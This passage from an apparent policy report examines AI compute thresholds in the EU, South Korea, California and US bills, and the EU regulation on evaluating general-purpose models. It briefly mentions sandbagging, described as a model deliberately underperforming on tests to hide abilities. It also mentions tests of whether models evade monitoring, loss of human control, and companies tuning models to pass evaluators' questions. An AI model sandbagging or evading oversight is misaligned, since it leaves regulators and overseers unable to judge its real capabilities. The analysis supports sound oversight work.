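If crossing a compute threshold only meant filling in a form, it would make sense to include many models that turn out to be harmless. Under the AI Act, however, a provider whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must evaluate the model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft, unless it persuades the Commission that these duties should not apply. A false alarm is therefore more burdensome than in Heim and Koessler's scheme, which explains why companies fight over the number.

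Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that smaller models often outperform larger ones, so the relationship between compute and risk is unreliable and changing. In her view, neither the EU's 10²⁵ nor the American 10²⁶ had a clear scientific justification. She also objected that the policies did not specify how to count the compute used by modern training methods, that they ignored data quality and other improvements, and that a fixed number would soon be out of date.

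Erben and colleagues accept much of this but answer that regulators can work around the problems. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, a ranking of the top models gives the number a rationale, and frequent reviews can keep it current. These replies are fair in principle, but they all depend on the Commission designating models and revising the threshold. Three years after the negotiators agreed on 10²⁵, the threshold had not changed.

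Later evidence has mostly supported Hooker on how well compute tracks ability. When lawmakers drafted the Act, pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement after pre-training, from reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers), synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, though the article forecast that growth would resume.

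Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. Erben and colleagues leave this extra compute out of the threshold because it is used after training, when a different company may be running the model. So the same model can be much more capable in one use than in another, even though its training compute is the same.

The leading companies disagree about what should replace compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A company would not go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that a staff member at the research group METR, writing in a personal capacity, thought a loss limit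 much better than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency.

Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. According to IT之家, he cited a loss of 0.902 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5, although o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's internal index of ability and GPT-4.5 scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore catch GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The AI Act's measure is better here because cumulative compute includes reinforcement learning. But it doesn't show how well a developer used that compute, and Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in ability.

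Kaplan would use several measures together, including benchmarks for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the companies. Anthropic has an interest in which measure regulators choose, since a company that gets more ability from each operation benefits from a threshold on compute. Kaplan, its chief science officer, was nonetheless arguing for measures that would cover its own models. Unlike with these alternatives, a regulator can know a model's compute before the model exists. This is a stronger reason to use compute to decide when a provider must first contact the regulator than to decide which finished models carry the full set of duties.

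### A review without a draft

The Commission has known for some time that the compute threshold was becoming outdated. It planned to brief member states in September 2025 on updating the threshold, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. An internal note from February 2026 ranked the threshold's review among the priorities for the rules the Commission still had to write under the AI Act, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

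The same note listed the criteria for designating models with systemic risk among the matters that could wait, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. This weakens the argument that designation will catch the models the threshold misses. The Commission can still designate models under the existing criteria in Annex XIII, but it had put off making them more precise, even though they matter more as compute becomes a worse guide to systemic risk.

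*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. In September Bertin Martens, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, said in an interview that hundreds would do so within a few years and that nobody knew how the AI Office would supervise them (聯合新聞網, *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, a Taiwanese news report). Epoch AI had concluded from its own projections that a rule based on compute must either cope with a large number of models or raise its threshold over time.

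The scientific panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. As of early December, there was no public draft delegated act to change the threshold.

The delay may be partly deliberate. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt models that many people consider among the most capable in the world, and lowering it would overwhelm a small office. Keeping it avoids a vote in Parliament and gives companies a stable rule, but each year 10²⁵ covers more models, and more capable ones. Parliament and the Council never decided that the duties should spread like this, but they have not stopped it. They could have set a new threshold when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the amendment left the rules for general-purpose models on their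 original timetable.

A government that sued to make the Commission amend the threshold would have a harder case than Sweden had over endocrine disruptors. Sweden could point to a legal deadline, but Article 51 sets none and requires an amendment only "when necessary". The government would first have to convince the judges that 10²⁵ no longer reflected the state of the art, and they would probably defer to the Commission on such a technical question.

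## Compute thresholds in South Korea and the United States

The EU set its compute threshold at 10²⁵ by statute and let the Commission change it, which the Commission has not yet done. South Korea, California and the US federal government have mostly chosen 10²⁶, ten times as much. They differ on who may change the figure, and the conditions they attach to it can matter more than the figure itself.

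### South Korea's decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act requires developers of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It defines these systems by their training compute but leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which the science ministry drafts and the cabinet approves.

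The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Officials have said that a system must also use the most advanced technology of its time and threaten widespread, serious harm to people's lives, safety or basic rights for the duties to apply. The rule is narrower than the EU's, under which the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In South Korea, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is exempt however dangerous it is.

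When the Act took effect, the ministry reportedly said that no model met the standard. Epoch AI had estimated by then that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If that estimate is right, the compute threshold alone does not explain why no model qualified. The ministry must have doubted the estimate or thought that Grok 4 did not meet the other conditions. A government that wants to build up its own AI industry has a reason to start with a light rule, and the duties would mostly fall on American companies anyway. But the Assembly voted for safety duties on the largest systems, and the decree apparently applied them to nobody at first.

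The extra conditions are also open to a legal objection, because the Act tells the cabinet to set an amount of compute and these conditions have nothing to do with compute. The Commission similarly relaxed a limit that lawmakers had set with its multiplier for diesel cars. A court could refuse to apply a decree that departs from its statute, but only if a case reached it, and a company that escapes a duty has no reason to sue.

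The National Assembly cannot veto a decree. The ministry has to send it to the responsible committee, and the Assembly can tell the government that the decree departs from the law, but the government does not have to change it. In 2015 the Assembly passed a bill that would have let it demand changes to decrees, but President Park Geun-hye vetoed the bill, arguing that it breached the separation of powers.

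### California's first attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation, while the $100 million threshold would have stayed in the statute. The Legislature's summary of the bill describes a new Board of Frontier Models within the agency. Legislative leaders would have appointed some of the board's members, so they would have influenced who chose the compute threshold without voting on it themselves.

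The agency would have had less power over the threshold than it seemed to. At the price Erben and colleagues cite, about $7 million per 10²⁵ operations, $100 million pays for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Lowering the compute figure would therefore have covered no additional models, because models that cost less than $100 million would still have failed the cost condition. As chips improved, $100 million would have paid for more operations each year, and the effective threshold would have risen without anyone deciding to raise it.

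Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He mainly objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead.

### What the experts advised

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. Lawmakers who want to spare start-ups can use revenue or staff numbers, those worried about dangerous abilities can use evaluation results, and those worried about disruption to society can use a model's number of users. Under this approach, someone must make a value choice about what the law is for before an expert can suggest a technical measure.

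The paper then considers how early a developer can know that it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Compute does well on timing. Evaluation results come only after training, so they cannot trigger duties about how to train a model. User numbers come even later.

The third question is a problem for every rule in this section. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check the compute that companies report. Governments often cannot tell how many models exceed the thresholds they set.

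Like Heim and Koessler, the California report recommends using compute only as a first filter. It warns against general measures of company size, because DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built a highly influential model, while a huge company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. It also recommends that lawmakers provide a way to replace the measure itself, not just change the number.

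### SB 53 keeps the number in the statute

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after his veto. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish information about each new one and report serious incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

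No agency can change these figures, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions. It must consider how early a company can tell that it is covered, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. These three questions come from the expert report. The experts also cautioned against generic size thresholds, but the legislature added the revenue test, probably because lawmakers cared more about sparing small companies than about covering every capable developer.

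SB 53 also requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that after the veto, state bills in California, New York and Michigan put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability. This reduces the harm of wrongly classing a company as a frontier developer, since the company then has to publish some documents. That is a reason to accept a lower threshold, but California kept the higher one.

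According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California and New York use the same 10²⁶ definition of a frontier model, as did a draft federal bill in June 2026. Going by Kaplan's disclosure about training compute, most of the models released in 2026 by Anthropic, a leading California AI company, probably fall outside the state's definition. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a competitor with equally efficient methods could choose not to.

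The definition will cover more models over time. Kumar and Manning expected 45 to 148 models to exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Their forecast assumes that developers keep increasing training compute, so Kaplan's figures are a reason to favour the low end of that range.

### A presidential order that disappeared

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ figure into American policy. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had machines linked at more than 100 gigabits a second. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³ operations,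 because officials worried that a small model could help someone design a pathogen.

These figures applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which it could then update whenever it saw fit. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The rule kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models but raised the network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

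Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The threshold lasted less than 15 months, and Congress had not voted on any part of it. A threshold set by executive order can be updated more easily than a statute as the technology changes, but a new president can also revoke it immediately.

### What the federal bills would fix in law

Members of Congress have since proposed writing a threshold into law, and nearly all have started from Biden's number. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill, covered models above 10²⁶ operations that were either broadly capable or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations. The Commerce Secretary would have sent Congress recommended changes at least every two years. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also used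 10²⁶ and let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

The most detailed of the later proposals is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and settle several value choices in the statute itself. For example, it would define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

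The bill defines three tiers of developer above the 10²⁶ threshold. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model above it. A "large" developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the revenue and spending figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit, and private bodies licensed by the Under Secretary would assess the very large ones.

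A company must meet both the revenue and the spending conditions to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that raised $4 billion from investors, spent $3 billion on training and sold nothing would not count as large, so it would not have to publish a framework. Yet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model that a company develops or uses internally, and a laboratory without customers can cause such harm. The spending condition addresses part of the California experts' objection to size thresholds, since it counts only money spent on AI.

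The licensed assessors would check whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This is close to the first section's formula for acting under uncertainty, except that it counts the model's benefits instead of the harm from a false alarm.

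Suppose assessors estimate that a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion a year. If the model brings its users $20 billion in benefits a year, it passes. An equally risky model from a smaller company, with benefits of $2 billion, fails. The test thus allows popular products to be more dangerous. It also weighs total benefits against total losses regardless of who receives them, though customers would get most of the benefits and bystanders could suffer much of the harm. Lawmakers might accept this, but it commits them to more than the phrase "acceptable levels" suggests.

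The Under Secretary would decide much of the rest. Within 180 days, the office would have to write minimum requirements for the frameworks, rules for licensing assessors, and criteria for which changes to a model require a new risk assessment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this rulemaking authority "narrow". It is narrow in subject, but each assessor would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would judge whether they were adequate. Congress would set the principle, but a private assessor and the Under Secretary would decide how to measure whether a company met it.

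### A threshold that only goes up

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute figure by regulation but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also notes. The revenue and spending amounts could also only go up. The Under Secretary would have to review all of these figures at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising or keeping them. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

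The Under Secretary can act alone to correct the threshold if it catches harmless models, but only a new law can correct it if it misses dangerous ones. This asymmetry is a value choice, which a member of Congress might defend by arguing that an official should not be able to impose duties on companies that lawmakers never meant to cover.

The bill's own criteria undercut that defence. The Under Secretary must set the threshold that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so they are mainly a reason to lower the threshold. Techniques that make a finished model compute for longer on each question are also a reason to lower it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability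 that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design and perhaps 10²⁴ in another that relies on such techniques. An Under Secretary who found that models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous would have to tell Congress and wait.

States might fill the gap. The July bill would have barred them from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would not override state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If that wording becomes law, California could presumably set a threshold lower than the federal one.

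### Licences and speed limits

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer proposals that go further than the revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the threshold for an advanced model would determine which products need the government's permission. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet standards that the government sets.

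The SAFE draft would also leave the most consequential choice to officials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to set and respect limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. While a compute threshold usually determines which companies have to assess and report risks, a limit on inputs would determine how much AI progress is allowed, affecting patients waiting for new drugs as well as workers who fear for their jobs.

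California may face the same choice. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Newsom recommended in late 2026 that the state be able to cap the computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research. Newsom's proposals are not law, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

### Who should be able to move the number

The table compares the ways of changing a threshold. The legislature can always pass a new law, so the last column lists only what else it can do.

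| Rule | Compute figure and conditions | Who can change the figure | The legislature's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, advanced technology and serious risk | Cabinet, by decree | Can object, without binding effect |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | State agency, from 2027 | Leaders appoint some board members |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature only | Receives yearly advice |
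| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Commerce Department or president | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Energy Secretary proposes | Must approve each change |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10²⁶, with tiers by revenue and spending | Under Secretary, upwards only | Can disapprove an increase |

The last entry is a weaker check than the European Parliament has over a delegated act. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both chambers can cancel an agency's rule by simple majority, but the president has to sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Presidents seldom sign resolutions that cancel their own officials' rules, so Congress mostly uses the power just after a new president takes office. Congress could not copy the European veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot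 cancel an executive decision by itself. This helps explain why Hawley and Blumenthal wanted Congress to approve each change beforehand.

Setting a threshold in a statute has a clear advantage, since elected members vote on it and voters can find out how they voted. But the number becomes outdated as training grows more efficient. Every American proposal in the table uses the figure that Biden's officials chose in 2023, 10²⁶ operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates from benchmark scores that efficiency has improved about sixfold a year. If so, 10²⁶ operations now produce a model that would have taken some 200 times as many in 2023. Even if the improvement were threefold a year, it would have taken nearly 30 times as many. Lawmakers seem to have copied the figure because it was already familiar, which is little evidence that danger begins there.

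An agency with the power to change a threshold may leave it alone, as the EU has with its 10²⁵ threshold. When agencies have changed a threshold, they have tended to relax the rule. The Commission raised its compute threshold for general-purpose models tenfold after a consultation, and the Commerce Department tripled the network speed threshold in its proposal. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and both changes may have been sensible. But companies that expect to be regulated read the drafts and send comments, while most people whom an unexamined model might harm don't know that a consultation is under way.

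Legislatures have sometimes written future changes to a limit into the law itself. In 2008, Congress voted for a schedule that cut the limit on lead in children's products to 600 parts per million, then 300, then 100 three years after the law passed, unless the safety agency found that manufacturers could not achieve the last step. That worked because everyone agreed that the limit should fall. The right direction for a compute threshold depends on whether the law is aimed at the few most advanced models or at a fixed level of danger. Lawmakers would have to choose between those aims before they could write a schedule, and that choice is not clear in any of these statutes or bills.

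The importance of letting officials change a threshold without a vote depends on what the threshold triggers. Under SB 53 it mainly triggers publication, so a department that could lower it by regulation would do little damage by setting it wrong. Yet SB 53 reserves every change for the legislature, while the SAFE draft would leave limits on the growth of AI to CAISI. Lawmakers could instead let an agency raise or lower the reporting threshold and require a vote of Congress for any general cap on development. Emergencies are an exception because Congress can't vote quickly enough to stop a dangerous release. The SAFE draft's emergency halting powers for the Commerce Secretary would take effect almost at once, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

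## Evaluating general-purpose AI models in the EU

Compute thresholds determine which companies have extra duties. Checking whether a company has met those duties, or how dangerous its model is, requires testing the model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk.

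*Article 92*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, outlines how the EU evaluates general-purpose AI models. The AI Office first consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may then ask for access to a model through an API, the interface software uses to send the model questions, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It has to give its reasons and a deadline, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. Lawmakers left the detailed arrangements to an implementing act, so national officials vote on them and Parliament has no veto.

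The Commission put the procedures for evaluations and fines into one regulation. Bertuzzi reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (2025) that national officials would discuss the procedures that December. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments for four weeks. It adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), on 20 July with the backing of the committee of national officials. The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land (2026).

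### What changed between March and July

Two trade associations, CCIA Europe (2026) for technology companies and BSA (2026) for software companies, thought the draft went too far. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) raised narrower points in its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* on behalf of actuaries, who use these models to set insurance prices. Uuk (2026) wrote *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Uuk supported most of the draft but wanted stricter rules on experts.

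| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Responses | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Up to everything the provider's staff can reach, including weights and source code | BSA: no weights or source code. Uuk: also versions without safeguards | Same list, which may go beyond staff access, but access must suit the evaluation |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to disable and remove them | CCIA Europe and BSA: delete the clause. Uuk: keep it | Provider may have to disable them |
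| Experts' independence | Contracts over the previous 12 months | Uuk: declarations of interest. CCIA Europe: a right to object | At least 12 months, with declarations and a right to comment |
| Market ban as an interim measure | Possible before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: delete it. Uuk: allow it during proceedings too | Unchanged |
| Time to answer findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |

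### Weights, source code and logs

BSA argued that evaluators do not need a model's weights, the parameter values learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers are supposed to guard them against theft, and each extra person with access adds a risk. A theft would harm the public as well as the company, since the thieves could remove the model's safeguards. BSA also noted that the voluntary Code of Practice lets companies offer outside evaluators an API, on-site testing or secure hardware instead.

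Uuk argued that testing a model through an API can miss the most serious problems. He cited a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in which METR warned that its own set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. Evaluators who see only a model's answers cannot easily tell whether it lacks an ability or is hiding it. If they have the weights, they can train the model further on the task and see whether the ability appears.

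The Commission mostly took Uuk's side. It kept weights, source code and hosting infrastructure on the list, and added that providers may not impose constraints that materially impede an evaluation. It conceded to the companies that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". According to PPC Land, the business association AI & Partners had asked for "necessary and proportionate". That wording would have required the Commission to show that less intrusive access would not be enough. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so a court might require this anyway, but only after a provider had received a demand with a deadline and the threat of a fine.

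Logs raise a similar conflict. If a company can see the AI Office's test questions in its logs, it can tune the model to pass them, making the next evaluation worthless. If it keeps no logs, it cannot detect an evaluator stealing the model's weights or dispute the evaluators' account. CCIA Europe pointed out that the Act requires providers to secure models with systemic risk. The Actuarial Association of Europe, whose members have no models to protect, argued that inspectors normally keep an audit trail and that without one the Commission may struggle to prove what it found.

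The Commission dropped the words "and remove" and kept the condition that disabling logs must be necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The regulation does not require the Commission's own evaluators to keep a log and seal it until a dispute arises, though such a rule would have protected both sides with little added burden.

### Who counts as independent

Before it appoints an expert, the Commission has to consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk found this weak compared with the rules of two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks its experts to declare their interests over the previous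 five.

A long exclusion would shut out many of the people who can test an advanced model, because they have worked for a company that makes one. Even Uuk proposed ignoring past ties until August 2028, so that people could move from industry into evaluation, and tightening the rules afterwards. With fewer capable testers, the AI Office may miss a danger, but a lax rule lets in testers who may go easy on a former employer or be hard on its competitors.

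Unlike the draft, the final text requires experts to declare their interests. Providers may also comment on an expert, but the Commission may end an appointment on those grounds only if the comments "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not qualify. Consumer groups and businesses that use the model have no such right. Uuk also wanted to stop experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an evaluation, in case they wrote a favourable assessment to get a job. The Commission did not adopt that, though it was stricter with the outside lawyers and technical advisers who read its file for a company under investigation. They must report any move to that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

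### Taking a model off the market

Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. The matter must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must have made a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. Waiting for a full investigation could leave a dangerous model in use for months or years. But if the Commission bans a harmless model, the provider and the businesses that built products on it lose sales. Acting on a preliminary finding means accepting more bans on harmless models to keep some dangerous ones out of use.

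CCIA Europe argued that this clause is unlawful because EU law grants interim powers over AI systems but not over the models inside them, and an implementing act cannot add powers to its basic act. The objection is serious because the two articles cited as the regulation's legal basis cover arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines, and a ban before any proceedings falls under neither. Lawmakers did foresee that models might leave the market, since Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one, but the regulation does not cite that article as its legal basis.

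When Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, they wrote interim measures into the law itself and limited each order to a specified period. By contrast, Regulation 2026/1755 sets no limit on how long a ban can last. It also does not provide for a prior hearing, although a company could rely on its right to be heard under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

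This is close to the border patrol case, in which the Court of Justice reserved decisions on serious interference with rights for the legislature. But a market ban interferes with a company's business rather than anyone's liberty, so the outcome is hard to predict. The deadline for suing to annul the regulation directly has passed, but a company that the Commission bans could still challenge the ban in court and argue that Article 5(3) is invalid.

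At a later stage, once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the provider has 21 days to answer. That is halfway between the 14 days in the draft and the four weeks CCIA Europe wanted. Providers may ask for more time, but their answer may not exceed 50 pages, excluding evidence in annexes. BSA did not get the oral hearing or the independent hearing officer it asked for, both of which exist in competition cases.

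Uuk's request that the Commission publish a summary of each evaluation also failed. The Commission can still publish its findings, but if it doesn't, members of Parliament will find it hard to judge how the AI Office uses its powers.

### The case that these rules are procedural

Defenders of the regulation can argue that it settles procedure and that lawmakers had already made the political choices in the Act. PPC Land described the draft as creating no new substantive obligations. Parliament and the Council had already required providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, allowed the Commission to test those models, and set the maximum fines. They also chose the examination procedure, knowing that it gives Parliament no veto. The General Court accepted a similar division of labour in the Austrian case on nuclear power, where lawmakers had set the aims and general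 conditions and the Commission applied them.

The defence is strong for the time to answer and for the five-year limit on imposing fines. It is reasonable for access, because lawmakers chose an open-ended phrase and somebody had to specify what it meant. It is weaker for logs, which Article 92 does not mention, and weakest for market bans.

When lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they put the Commission in sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own model and of those inside very large online platforms and search engines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the new articles put inspection powers, fines and rights of defence into the Act itself. The Commission's draft implementing regulation for these systems, published on 12 October, has only nine articles, which cover access to the file, business secrets and time limits for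 fines.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft and asked for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. The Commission planned to adopt the regulation by the end of the year. So for these systems, elected lawmakers wrote the intrusive powers and left the procedural details to officials, whereas for models, officials also wrote some of the powers.

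### Who decides what to test for

Regulation 2026/1755 covers how the AI Office gains access to a model. It does not specify which dangers evaluators should look for, how hard they should try to provoke them, or what result counts as failure. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to mitigate the risks, but it does not specify these details either. Companies find most of them in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025.

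Independent experts appointed by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the consultations, and model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. Meta refused to sign.

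The Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with large cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over a model

Companies must look for other systemic risks. When they test a model, they must try to draw out its abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could.

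Under the chapter, each signatory defines its own risk tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, and decides at which tier the risk becomes unacceptable. For example, one company might put a model in its top tier for chemical weapons if it helps chemistry graduates complete one step that they could not complete with a search engine, while a competitor might require two steps. If both had models that helped with only one step, only the first company would have to add safeguards before release. Each company must justify its tiers to the AI Office, which can disagree and eventually fine it. Still, the company makes the first decision about how much risk the public should bear, whereas regulators set the limits for lead in food.

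Outsiders have few ways to object. The Commission and the AI Board judged the Code of Practice adequate in August 2025, without a vote in Parliament. A company that objects to the Code can decline to sign it and prove compliance another way. Someone who thinks a company's risk tiers are too lax can complain to the AI Office or the press.

The signatories also help decide what the Code means in practice, through a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its third meeting, the taskforce discussed asking each provider to forecast when its future models would exceed the highest risk tier reached by any of its existing models, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. It also discussed realistic scenarios for testing manipulation, for example in chatbots and in other companies' apps. The companies know most about how people use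 their models, but they also benefit from scenarios that their models pass. Neither Parliament nor the committee of national officials votes on the taskforce's work.

The European Commission also publishes studies that offer guidance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a single commitment in the Code, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and adds a detailed checklist. The checklist is voluntary, but a cautious company will probably follow it.

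The scientific panel is more independent. The Commission selected its 60 members, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel advises on evaluation methods and can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a dangerous model, which allows the office to open an evaluation but does not require it to.

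The Commission may appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. CCIA Europe objected that experts who warn about risks should not then test for them. This objection is reasonable when a panel member has argued for the alert that prompted the evaluation. Keeping that member off the evaluation would easily solve the problem. The regulation's independence rules do not cover this case because they concern ties to companies.

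The first enforcement steps have been modest. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing the replies. Arab48 notes that such a request does not imply a violation.

### What the available tests can measure

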